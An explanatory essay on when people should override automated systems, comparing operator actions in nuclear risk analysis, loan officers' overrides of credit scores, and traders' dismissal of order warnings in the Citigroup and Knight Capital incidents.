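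The curves for risk achievement worth are based roughly on core damage frequencies of 100 per million years, between Levels I and II, and 10, between Levels II and III. If the crew in the illustration always failed, the frequency would be 208 per million years, so the action would probably qualify for Level I, the most detailed review.

This result doesn't depend on whether analyst A or analyst B is right, because multiplying the risk achievement worth by the estimated core damage frequency gives R(1), which does not contain *p*. A plant therefore can't avoid scrutiny by assuming that its operators almost never fail, which makes the measure useful for deciding which estimates to check.

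Fussell-Vesely importance identifies actions that risk achievement worth can miss. If a plant's analysts give an action no credit, its risk achievement worth is exactly 1, because the calculation already assumes the action fails. Its Fussell-Vesely importance can still be high, and in the illustration it is 0.96. The NRC says staff should screen such actions too, rather than assume an action is unimportant because the plant chose not to rely on it. More generally, an error in *p* moves the two measures in opposite directions, so using both reduces the chance that a bad estimate leads to too little review.

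Assessing the human action separately also prevents equipment improvements from hiding its importance. The NRC gives the example of a boiling-water reactor whose owner improves the reliability of cooling for the suppression pool, a large reservoir of water that absorbs heat in an accident. The change as a whole lowers risk, but at most such reactors the operators' part in cooling the pool has a very high risk achievement worth, so the action may still need a detailed review.

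A plant may also propose replacing a proven automatic component with a human action that it only assumes is reliable. If the plant's analysts assume a low error probability *p*, the calculated increase in risk will be small. Setting *p* to 1 shows how much of the plant's safety would depend on that assumption.

A plant may ask its operators to stand in for a broken automatic system for a few weeks. NRC staff assess temporary changes like this differently, by multiplying the increase in core damage frequency by the time it will last. A result below 0.5 in a million is in the lowest of the NRC's three risk regions, and one above 5 in a million is in the highest. For instance, an increase of 20 per million years for 30 days gives about 1.6 in a million, which is in the middle region.

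A weakness of this multiplication is that an increase of 100 per million years, ten times the total risk of the illustrated plant, would stay in the lowest region if it lasted only a day. The NRC acknowledges that a strict reading could allow large increases for short periods, and it tells staff to consider the combined effect if a plant makes several such requests.

Staff can then raise or lower the level of review by one step based on factors the model leaves out. They ask whether one person will now do the work of two, whether someone with less training will do it, and whether heat, noise or radiation will make it harder. They also ask whether the operator will go from checking that something happens to making it happen. Staff can lower the level if the crew only gains time for a familiar action.

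For new plants and other applications, the NRC reviews the whole human side of the design under a separate document, NUREG-0711. One of its twelve elements is the treatment of important human actions. *Important Human Actions for Advanced Reactors* (2025) explains that designers have to identify these actions, then design the plant so that people are less likely to make mistakes and can detect and recover from the ones they do make.

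### Testing the estimates in simulators

Real accidents supply almost no data on human error, so researchers turn to control-room simulators, where crews already train. The NRC's SACADA database collects results from plants' routine training. Instructors describe the difficulties in each scenario and record how the crew performed. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute developed a similar system, HuREX, which counts errors and opportunities for error in simulator sessions. Dividing the errors by the opportunities gives an estimated error probability for a type of task.

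Both databases need many attempts to test small error probabilities. To show with 95% confidence that an error probability is no higher than 0.01, researchers would need 299 attempts without a failure. To show that it is no higher than 0.001, they would need nearly 3,000. They can collect that many for common steps such as reading a gauge, which operators repeat many times in every session. But simulating a rare accident once takes a whole session, and the difficulty of handling it may differ from the combined difficulty of its steps.

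Pooling different crews and scenarios makes the sample larger but mixes easy and hard cases. An average error probability of 0.01 could mean that every crew fails at a task once in 100 attempts, or that all crews fail under one rare set of conditions and almost never otherwise. Risk analysts need to know which is true, because the accident they are assessing may produce those conditions.

The International HRA Empirical Study tested methods of human reliability analysis (HRA) at the Halden Reactor Project's simulator in Norway. Researchers recorded how fourteen crews from European nuclear plants dealt with simulated accidents. Teams of analysts who had not seen the results used different methods to predict the crews' performance in the same scenarios. The researchers then compared the predictions with what the crews did. The aim, according to the NRC's summary report, was to understand the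 methods' strengths and weaknesses.

There were two kinds of accident. In one, a tube broke inside a steam generator, and water from the reactor's cooling circuit leaked into the steam system. In the other, the plant lost feedwater, as in the illustration above. The researchers defined nine possible human failures in the first kind and four in the second. They judged the predictions partly by whether the tasks with the highest predicted error probabilities were the ones crews found hardest.

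*Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* points out that earlier benchmarks had mostly compared the methods with one another. Such a comparison can show that analysts disagree but not which of them is right. The Halden study also looked at the analysts' explanations. An analyst may predict the right error probability for the wrong reason, and a plant that tries to fix the wrong problem won't become safer.

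Fourteen crews are enough to tell a hard task from an easy one. If half of them fail at one task and none fail at another, the first is almost certainly harder. But 14 crews are too few to check the failure probabilities used in a risk assessment. Even if all of them succeed at a task, its true failure rate could be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. The study could therefore support an analyst's ranking of tasks, but it couldn't show whether the failure probability for an easy task should be 0.01 or 0.001.

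Two predictions could also disagree because of the methods or because of the people using them. To address this, the follow-up study in the United States had several teams apply each method to the same scenarios. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports that this design let researchers separate the analyst's effect from the method's and identify parts of the methods that analysts applied differently. Such differences can easily arise, since both analysts in the illustration could cite SPAR-H's rules on stress.

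Crews in control room simulators, like the pilots in flight simulator experiments, are also probably more alert than usual because they expect trouble. But they have less to lose than a crew in a real accident, so it is hard to say which way the results are biased overall.

### Three Mile Island: when the operators should have done nothing

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal feedwater. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling pumps started automatically to replace the lost water, but the operators throttled them, and part of the core melted.

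The operators acted as they did because their instruments showed a high water level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the pressure in the cooling circuit, and they had been trained to avoid filling it completely. They took the reading to mean that the reactor had too much water, but the circuit was losing water. A light on the control panel suggested that the relief valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

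The presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. In the two-by-two table, their intervention is an override of a correct output.

The formula R(*p*) = *a* + *bp* doesn't account for harmful actions by the crew. Its worst case is *p* = 1, in which the crew never does what the plant needs. Specialists call failing to take a needed action an error of omission, and taking a harmful one an error of commission. Risk assessments have concentrated on omissions, which are easier to list because the procedures list what operators should do, and there are far more things they shouldn't do.

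An analyst can add a term for the harmful action:

R = *a* + *bp* + *cq*

Here *c* is how often the plant gets into a state in which stopping the automatic cooling would damage the core, and *q* is the probability that the crew stops it. For illustration, let *c* be 1,000 per million years and *q* be 0.01. The harmful action then adds 10 core damage accidents per million years, which doubles the total from 10 to 20.

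In this illustration, the crew prevents 198 accidents per million years by starting the cooling by hand and causes 10 by stopping the automatic cooling, a net reduction of 188. The net reduction would be zero if *q* were 0.198. A model that left out the harmful action would understate the total risk by half and overstate the useful action's risk achievement worth as 20.8 instead of 10.9.

Estimating *q* is harder than estimating *p*. A crew may misread the situation and stop the cooling, and the chance of this depends on which instruments have failed, what the readings resemble and what the crew has learned to fear. An analyst who doesn't think of a misleading combination of these factors can't give it a probability. Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to MCAS had the same kind of gap.

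Three Mile Island also shows that operators can make mistakes even when they have many hours to respond, as Whaley and colleagues point out. They argue that an analyst who wants to use a very low error probability because the crew has ample time should ask how likely the crew is to make a mistake it can't recover from. The wrong diagnosis at Three Mile Island also affected more than one decision, and their fourth step is meant to capture this kind of dependence.

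After the accident, US plants rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms. A crew can now respond to signs that the core is losing its cooling without first identifying the cause. This should reduce the harm from a wrong diagnosis, though operators can still misread a symptom.

### Reactors that need less from their operators

Some newer reactors are designed to get through the first hours or days of an accident without any operator action. Westinghouse's AP1000, for example, uses gravity, natural circulation and stored water to cool the core, so it doesn't need pumps or a crew to start them. Such a design makes *b* in the formula very small, because accidents that only the crew can stop become very rare.

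The importance measures can be misleading for these reactors. Suppose that *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2 per million years, while *p* is still 0.01. The core damage frequency is then 0.012 per million years. The risk achievement worth is 17.5 and the Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.17, close to the values for the older plant. But the action removes only about 0.2 accidents per million years, compared with 198 at the older plant. The ratios are similar only because the rest of the risk is smaller too. NUREG-1764's curves depend on the core damage frequency, so a high ratio alone would not trigger a detailed review.

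Operators may still be able to raise the risk at a reactor that doesn't need them to act. Unless the designers also prevent people from closing the wrong valve or shutting down a working cooling system, *q* does not fall along with *b*. Harmful actions could then account for most of the operators' influence on risk, and a list of important human actions that included only required ones would omit them.

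Suppose the older plant in the illustration installs an automatic controller that starts the emergency cooling when the backup pumps fail, and that the controller fails 5 times in 1,000. The crew remains as a backup, but its error probability rises from 0.01 to 0.2 because it now seldom practises the action and has less time to act when the controller fails. These invented figures give the following frequencies per million years.

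| | Core damage frequency | Risk removed by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Crew alone | 8 + 200 × 0.01 = 10 | 198 |
| Controller alone | 8 + 200 × 0.005 = 9 | none |
| Controller with crew as backup | 8 + 200 × 0.005 × 0.2 = 8.2 | 0.8 |

The plant is safest with both the crew and the controller, even though the crew is twenty times as likely to fail when called upon and removes less than a hundredth of the risk it removed before. But the crew now removes so little risk that if wrongful overrides of the controller caused more than 0.8 accidents per million years, the plant would be safer if operators could not override it.

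## Lending: overrides of credit scores

Bad loans, unlike core damage accidents, are common enough to count. A bank makes thousands of lending decisions a year and usually finds out within a few years which borrowers repaid, so it can check many of its loan officers' overrides against real results. It can't do this for applicants it refused, because they had no loan to repay.

### The cut-off and the two kinds of override

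A credit score ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. Statisticians derive it from the records of earlier borrowers. The bank sets a cut-off score, then approves applicants at or above it and refuses those below it, unless a loan officer overrides the result.

A low-side override approves an applicant who scored below the cut-off. A high-side override refuses one who scored above it. The following formulas come from the OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States:

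- low-side override rate = approvals below the cut-off / all applicants below the cut-off
- high-side override rate = refusals above the cut-off / all applicants above the cut-off

Suppose 8,000 people apply to a bank, of whom 2,000 score below the cut-off and 6,000 above it. Officers approve 200 of the low scorers and refuse 300 of the high scorers. The low-side rate is 10%, the high-side rate is 5%, and the override rate for all applicants is 6.25%. If the bank instead divided its 200 low-side approvals by the 5,900 loans it made, it would report a low-side rate of 3.4%. The OCC noted that lenders calculated these rates in different ways.

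Some banks use a band instead of a single cut-off. For example, applicants who score between 190 and 210 might go to an analyst, who decides without a recommendation from the score. Banks commonly left these cases out of their override figures. The OCC called this inappropriate and told banks to measure from the top of the band. If 1,000 of the invented bank's 2,000 low scorers were in the band, including 180 of the 200 who were approved, leaving the band out would cut the low-side rate from 10% to 2% and exclude the cases in which people had the most influence.

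The OCC divided overrides into three types by reason. Policy overrides follow special rules that management has set for certain kinds of application, so they provide little evidence of an officer's own judgement. Informational overrides rest on facts that the model lacks, such as large deposits at the bank. Intuitive overrides rest on "gut feeling".

Banks usually record the reason for an override as a code. FICO, which develops credit scores, recommends in *Model Management Best Practices* avoiding vague codes such as "general" or "miscellaneous". Even a specific code records only the reason the officer gave, and an officer who acted on a hunch can usually give a more acceptable reason.

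### What supervisors ask for

In 1997 the OCC expected banks to track overrides by reason, measure how the resulting loans performed and phase out any kind of override that they couldn't show to be effective. It was concerned that too many overrides would defeat the purpose of scoring, but it accepted a temporary increase while a bank moved from human judgement to an automated system and staff gained confidence in the system.

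The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, treated overrides as evidence about the model as well as the officer. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, were a sign that it needed revision.

Adding information to the credit model makes sense when loan officers repeatedly use it to override scores. If they approve low scorers with large deposits and those borrowers repay, the bank can add deposits to the model. The officers then have fewer errors to correct, although their knowledge now influences every application.

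On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new joint guidance, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the 1997 document on credit scoring. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which contains the new text, does not mention overrides. The agencies still recommend comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes. They also recommend using such comparisons to check expert judgement that forms a large part of a model's design, which is different from checking an officer's decision to depart from the model.

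The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor management of models. Tracking overrides is no longer part of the guidance, but a US bank may still do it because the results are useful or to show that it obeys fair-lending law.

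Article 172(3) of the European Union's Capital Requirements Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), covers banks that use their own ratings of borrowers to calculate how much capital they need. These banks must document when human judgement may override the inputs or outputs of a rating and who may approve an override. They must also record each override and the staff responsible, then analyse how the affected loans perform, including the results for each responsible staff member.

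Because the rule covers inputs, banks must record cases where an officer overrides an input and then accepts the resulting rating. Under European Banking Authority guidelines, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017), judgement can also enter in a third way, through qualitative variables in the model.

A changed rating can be easier to check than a refusal. If an officer lowers a borrower's grade and the bank lends anyway, whether the borrower repays gives some evidence about whether the officer was right. The evidence is imperfect because the bank may have lent less or charged more due to the lower grade, which could affect repayment.

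Each officer will often make too few overrides for the results to mean much. Suppose the acceptable share of bad loans is 4% and each officer makes 20 overrides. An officer whose true rate is 4% has a 19% chance of two or more bad loans, while one whose true rate is 9% has a 15% chance of none. The bank also has to wait for the results, because according to the OCC, the quality of newly accepted borrowers can take 18 to 24 months to become apparent.

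None of these rules sets a numerical limit on overrides. The OCC told each bank to set its own maximum, because a reasonable level depends on the product and on whether the score determines the decision or only informs it. BankersOnline, a question-and-answer site for bankers, calls a 10% limit "word on the street" and says it is not in the examination procedures. Anaptyss' *SR 11-7 Compliance*, a vendor's guide, gives 5% in a quarter as an example of a rate that could trigger an alert. These numbers are industry custom. The invented bank could report 10%, 6.25%, 3.4% or 2% for the same decisions. A very low override rate may also matter in the EU, where the Court of Justice has ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

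### Results for approvals, none for refusals

Suppose that 18 of the invented bank's 200 low-side approvals (9%) turn out to be bad loans, and that the highest acceptable share is 4%, or 8 loans. If the true rate were 4%, 18 or more bad loans would occur by chance only about once in 800 times.

A bank can choose the acceptable share using FICO's rule of thumb that low-side approvals should perform no worse than loans just above the cut-off. Those are the riskiest loans the bank will make on the score alone. If the officers' low-side approvals perform worse, the bank could make better loans by approving fewer of them.

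Yet these officers would look excellent if judged by override precision. If every borrower who repaid counts as a scoring error that the officer caught, 182 of the 200 overrides were right, which gives a precision of 91% and a net effect of +164. These measures are misleading because they treat declining a borrower who would have repaid as equal to approving one who defaults.

If lending breaks even when 4% of loans are bad, one bad loan costs as much as 24 good ones earn. The 200 approvals included 182 good loans and 18 bad ones, so their net return was 182 − (18 × 24) = −250 times the profit on one good loan. The officers' approvals therefore lost the bank money, although about ten were good for every bad one.

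The officers may still have known something the score didn't capture. Suppose 15% of all applicants with the same scores would have failed to repay. Only 9% of the officers' borrowers failed, so the officers chose much better than chance, but not well enough to justify the loans. A bank needs both comparisons, because the first shows whether the officers have useful information and the second shows whether they should be making these exceptions.

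The bank has no repayment data for the 300 high-side refusals. These are selective outcomes, like those of defendants whom a bail judge detains. The bank can therefore judge only the other kind of override, which accounts for 200 of the 500 cases in this example.

The missing results could reverse the conclusion about the officers. Refusing a good customer costs one unit, and refusing a bad one saves 24. The table shows some possibilities.

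| Refused applicants who would have failed to repay | Value of the 300 refusals | Value of all 500 overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | −300 | −550 |
| 12 (4%) | 0 | −250 |
| 22 (7.3%) | +250 | 0 |
| 45 (15%) | +825 | +575 |

If more than 22 of the 300 would have failed to repay, the officers' overrides made money overall, even though every result the bank can see suggests a loss.

High-side refusals also affect the standard for judging low-side approvals. FICO points out that if officers are good at refusing the worst applicants just above the cut-off, the remaining loans there perform better than they would have if the score alone had decided. Low-side approvals are judged against those loans, so good refusals make the approvals look worse.

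### Estimating what refused applicants would have done

Lenders use statistical methods called reject inference to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. The simplest method assumes they would have failed to repay at the same rate as approved applicants with the same scores. If that rate were 3%, the invented bank would infer that 9 of its 300 refused applicants would have failed to repay, and that the refusals had cost it 75 units.

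But this has the same weakness as comparing detained defendants with similar ones who were released. It assumes that the officers' extra information is worthless, so it can't test whether that information has any value.

If a refused applicant borrows elsewhere, credit bureau records may show whether they repaid. This provides a real outcome, but only for people another lender accepted, and the loan may have been smaller or more expensive.

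A more direct remedy is to approve some of the applicants whom officers want to refuse. FICO suggests doing this for a small portion of them if a bank has many high-side overrides. The bank should pick them at random, because picking the most promising ones would make the officers' refusals look too harsh.

Suppose the invented bank approves 60 of the 300 applicants at random and 3 of them fail to repay. The estimated default rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%. That range includes rates at which the refusals lost the bank money and rates at which they more than made up for the bad approvals. The bank would need a larger test, which would mean lending to more people whom its officers expected to struggle with the debt. Keeping the loans small would limit the harm, but small loans may be easier to repay than the ones the applicants wanted.

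### An experiment with a slider

Researchers can also randomise how much discretion lenders have. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) did this with 428 lenders and close to 500,000 borrowers. The lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later, an arrangement called trade credit. They subscribed to Credit2B, a company whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time. Credit2B uses this prediction to calculate a score and a recommended credit limit.

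At the end of November 2018, about half the lenders, chosen at random, received a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit. Credit2B told them to use it if they had private information about a customer. The other lenders still saw only the recommendation. Neither group knew about the experiment.

Even without the slider, some lenders could depart from the recommendation within limits or with a senior manager's approval, while others had to follow it strictly. The experiment therefore compared more discretion with less, rather than people with a machine acting alone.

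Credit2B didn't save the slider's movements, so Costello and colleagues inferred its use from the gap between the recommended limit and the amount lent. Before the slider was introduced, this gap averaged about 51% of the recommended limit in both groups. It then grew by about 18 percentage points more among lenders with the slider than among those without it. The total lending of those with the slider didn't change detectably, but they made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and moved some credit from the safest customers to those with lower scores.

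To test whether these changes were wise, the researchers took each lender's December 2018 portfolio and followed the same customers through January and February 2019. If lenders had useful information, they would have allocated more money to customers whose payments were about to improve. The researchers interpret their results as showing that late payments fell 13% more in the slider group. The share of loans sent to debt collectors also fell by 0.6 percentage points more, and customers' average credit score from Experian, a separate company that scores them from 0 to 100, rose by nearly 3 points more.

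The improvement came mainly from privately held businesses with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. Discretion made no detectable difference to late payments by publicly traded companies or by private businesses that were on social media. One explanation is that the model already had enough information about them. Lenders may know things about less visible businesses from dealing with them directly. One lender had noted a rumour that a customer had lost its largest buyer, information that is hard to turn into a model variable.

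Extra discretion appeared to make late payment worse among customers who had many suppliers. Costello and colleagues report that orders grew 68% more in the slider group, and suggest that lenders knowingly took more risk to win sales. If so, a measure based only on repayment would count a deliberate commercial choice as a mistake.

I put little weight on the 68% figure. The regression estimates an effect of 0.679 on the logarithm of orders, which is an increase of about 97%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 270%. Such a large increase in two months is also hard to reconcile with unchanged total lending. The order data cover each lender's whole business, so they can't show whether the extra orders came from the customers that lenders were competing for.

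The design handles missing outcomes better than an ordinary override log. When a lender lowers a customer's limit, the customer usually still borrows something, so the researchers can see results for cuts as well as increases. They could not directly observe outright refusals, but they found similar results in a separate check that treated a customer's disappearance from the data as a refusal.

Part of the improvement in late payments could have happened even if the lenders had no private information, because the slider group had shifted credit towards customers with lower scores, and businesses that have recently done badly often recover somewhat. The researchers also followed payments for only two months and did not register their choice of subgroups in advance, although a machine-learning method later picked out similar ones. Costello served on Credit2B's advisory board. The results support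 giving lenders some discretion over little-known businesses, but they are much weaker evidence of how many of those loans would eventually go bad.

### When people help and when they don't

*Rise of the Machines (2024)* reports a randomised experiment at a large car-loan company, in which loans approved by an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits than those approved by people and had a 6.8% lower default rate. People and the algorithm performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones.

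This seems to conflict with the slider experiment, where discretion helped most when least was known about the customer. But the car-loan experiment compared people with an algorithm that replaced them, while the slider let people adjust an algorithm's recommendation. A supplier may also have private information from years of dealing with a business, whereas a car-loan officer typically sees an application from a stranger, and the complexity of that application doesn't by itself give the officer private information.

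Incentives may also explain some of the difference. In the car-loan experiment, the algorithm's advantage was larger at approval thresholds where the officer's interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. For example, an officer paid by the number of loans has a reason to approve a doubtful applicant.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found a similar pattern at a company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers there receive a recommendation from an AI model and make the final decision. Compared with following the recommendations alone, the officers added more profit when they used more soft information (information that is hard to express as numbers) and less when their incentives conflicted with the company's. Slides about the study from ABFER, a network of economics and finance researchers, list examples from the officers' written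 comments, including business prospects, family support and explanations of lawsuits.

The instructions officers receive may also matter. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. This is a reason not to treat an officer's net effect as a fixed personal skill. An officer who improves decisions at a bank that expects her to check the score might add nothing at one that rewards her for agreeing quickly.

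### Who gets the exceptions

US law forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of characteristics such as race, religion or sex. If a score alone decides who gets a loan, applicants get different results only because their scores differ, which is not unequal treatment of this kind. Overrides make such treatment possible because an officer may make an exception for one applicant and not for another with the same score.

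An interviewee in American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models* warned that lenders who frequently override scores risk applying their criteria inconsistently. He accepted that a bank might want more overrides to expand some kind of lending, as long as it made them "on a fair and equal basis".

Tracking repayment may not reveal that officers grant exceptions unevenly. Suppose the invented bank's 2,000 low scorers belong to two groups of 1,000 with the same range of scores. Officers approve 150 applicants from the first group and 50 from the second. Of those approved, 14 in the first group (9.3%) and 4 in the second (8%) fail to repay. The default rates are similar, even though applicants in the first group were three times as likely to get an exception.

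This difference could arise without discrimination, since more applicants in the first group may have had large deposits or good collateral. But the similar repayment rates don't rule discrimination out, because the officers may have overlooked equally good applicants in the second group, whose outcomes nobody can observe.

Under the 1997 guidance, OCC examiners could compare individual files. They might start with applicants whom officers had approved by override, look for applicants from a protected group whom the bank had refused with similar scores, and ask whether the refused applicants were as well qualified. They could do the reverse with high-side refusals. Examiners didn't need to know how the refused applicants would have repaid, but they depended on what officers had written in the files.

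Discrimination can also happen before an applicant is scored. A loan officer might help one applicant improve her application, or enter her circumstances more generously than another's. The OCC advised banks to give all applicants similar help and to specify who could override a score and under what circumstances.

The strongest reply to the fairness concern is that loan officers have information the score leaves out. Someone with little credit history may score poorly even though her bank has seen her pay rent on time for years. A bank that forbade overrides would treat her the same as every other low scorer, but her score would be no more accurate. Lu's experiment also suggests that questioning a recommendation can make lending fairer.

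But officers can only use the information they have, and they may know more about applicants who already bank with them or who feel comfortable explaining their circumstances. A bank could reduce these applicants' advantage by asking everyone near the cut-off for the same extra evidence, such as records of rent payments. It could then test whether that evidence predicts repayment and, if so, add it to the score. This would work less well for what an officer learns over years of dealing with a customer, because a new applicant cannot provide it.

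## Trading: warnings, limits and stop controls

A trader who overrides a warning about an order can see the result within minutes, whereas a bank may wait two years to learn whether a loan officer was right to override a credit score. But by the time the trader sees the result, the firm may have sold far more than it meant to.

In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London dismissed hundreds of correct warnings about a mistaken order, and automatic limits then stopped most of it. In August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital traded for about 45 minutes while staff tried to find the problem.

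### Three controls with different defaults

British regulators use the term "soft block" for a warning that appears when an order exceeds some threshold. The trader can dismiss the warning and go ahead. A hard block is a limit that the trader can't override. The system cancels any order that exceeds it before the order reaches the market. A stop control, or kill switch, cancels every order that has not yet traded.

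These controls differ in what happens when nobody acts. If the trader leaves the desk, an order with a soft block waits for an answer, while a hard block cancels the order anyway. A faulty system keeps trading until someone uses the manual stop control. Some firms also have automatic controls that suspend an order after it has started trading, for example if the price has moved too far, and the order stays suspended until staff release it.

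Only the soft block gives the trader something to override. With a hard block, the human judgement comes earlier, when someone chooses the threshold.

### How $58 million became $444 billion

Two British regulators investigated the Citigroup case and fined Citigroup's London broker in May 2024. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms behave in markets, fined it £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of large banks and investment firms, fined it £33.9 million.

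According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's order. The order system had separate fields for the value in dollars and the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

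The trader checked the size in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down and the system used −1 instead, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right to the trader. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a single pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 hard blocks among them, which leaves 646 soft warnings. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without scrolling down. The only warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing data, it read that the total could not be found.

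A second pop-up then showed that the remaining 291 orders were worth about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

The missing price and the long list help to explain why the trader dismissed the first pop-up, but not the second, which showed a total more than 3,000 times the intended one. Habit may be part of the explanation. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up about price limits that turned out to be a sign of a software fault. That trader said such pop-ups were frequent.

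### What stopped the sale

The FCA traces the order through the firm's systems as follows.

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading algorithm | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent for trading | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended automatically during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

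The hard blocks removed 56% of the basket's value, even though the firm had set them very high. One cancelled any individual share order above $2 billion. The average order in the mistaken basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so an order could be thousands of times too large and still pass. After the incident, Citigroup lowered the $2 billion limit to $250 million.

The trading algorithm also gave people time to react, because it was designed to spread the sale over the day and sent only small parts of each order to the market. It did this to get a better price, not as a safety control, but without it the same delay in noticing the mistake could have been much more expensive.

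The $1.4 billion sold was 0.3% of the amount entered but 24 times the amount intended, and Citigroup lost $48 million. Several European share indices dropped at the same time, and one fell just over 4% within five minutes.

The staff monitoring for such problems did not stop the sale. The team that normally monitored these orders was on scheduled leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Instead, it answered clients' questions about the falling market and called other desks to find the cause. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the sale.

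The trader was the first to notice a problem, when a risk screen at 09:07 showed a bet of $800 million against the market instead of the expected bet of about $1.1 billion in its favour. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the remaining orders at 09:10:30.

The same trader let the error through and then stopped it. A log of dismissed warnings would record only the first action, and a log of cancellations alone would make the trader look like the firm's most effective safeguard that morning.

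### Limits can be replayed, but people can't

The regulators could work out what a different hard block would have done by applying its threshold to the recorded order. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. The same limit in London would have cancelled the entire basket. An existing limit on order size relative to a share's normal daily trading would also have cancelled it, if the firm had applied that limit to orders sent through the algorithm.

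Nobody can replay the trader's decision in this way. The FCA criticised the pop-up because it mixed hard and soft blocks and let traders dismiss warnings they had not read. A shorter, clearer warning would probably have worked better, but the case doesn't show how many traders would have heeded it. Citigroup could estimate this by seeding a realistic simulation with baskets of the wrong size and recording what traders do.

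Hard blocks also depend on people, who can set them badly or change them. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by 5%. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the threshold to 15%, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident more than two years later. During the incident, the control suspended only eight orders. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, says in its *Market Access Rule* guidance that firms should make sure temporary limits return to their earlier values.

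The PRA also found that traders in another part of the firm had made about 985 changes to a size limit in 14 months without the approval they needed. Only 31 raised the limit, so most did not allow larger trades. But a trader who can raise a hard block has the authority to override it, even if every later order stays within the raised limit. An override log would not record the change to the limit.

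### Knight Capital: staff who noticed but couldn't stop it

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes a software fault rather than a mistyped number. The fault was in the program that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still contained an old function the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of this function that counted the shares already traded, without testing whether the function still worked. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on the old function.

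When the market opened on 1 August 2012, orders carrying that signal activated the old function on the eighth server. Without the counter, the server kept sending orders after customers had received all the shares they wanted. The system made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted purchases of about $3.5 billion in some shares and unwanted sales of about $3.15 billion in others, and lost over $460 million.

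Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the problem by naming the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to any control that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, so anyone watching had to know it already.

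The technology team then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too and made the problem worse. As at Three Mile Island, people who had misunderstood a fault interfered with equipment that was working properly.

Disconnecting the system would have stopped the orders even if no one understood the fault. The crew of Lion Air flight 610 could likewise have cut the power to the trim motor without knowing about MCAS. A firm that waits to find the cause before stopping a faulty system gives it time to do more damage, even though engineers often need to know the cause to repair it.

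Disconnecting Knight's program would have interrupted service to many customers, because it handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. But Knight's eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of faulty trading, so an early stop would almost certainly have cost less. The SEC found that Knight lacked procedures for such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

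### Measuring dismissals

These cases suggest measuring the share of dismissed warnings that traders were wrong to dismiss. Override precision is the remaining share, so if 2% of dismissals were wrong, precision was 98%.

Trading firms can measure this more easily than lenders can, because they can compare an order with the client's instructions or the trader's plan, whether or not the order went ahead. Citigroup didn't make this comparison systematically. In August 2020, 21 months before the incident, its internal auditors reported that overrides of soft blocks in this order system "are not monitored for appropriateness".

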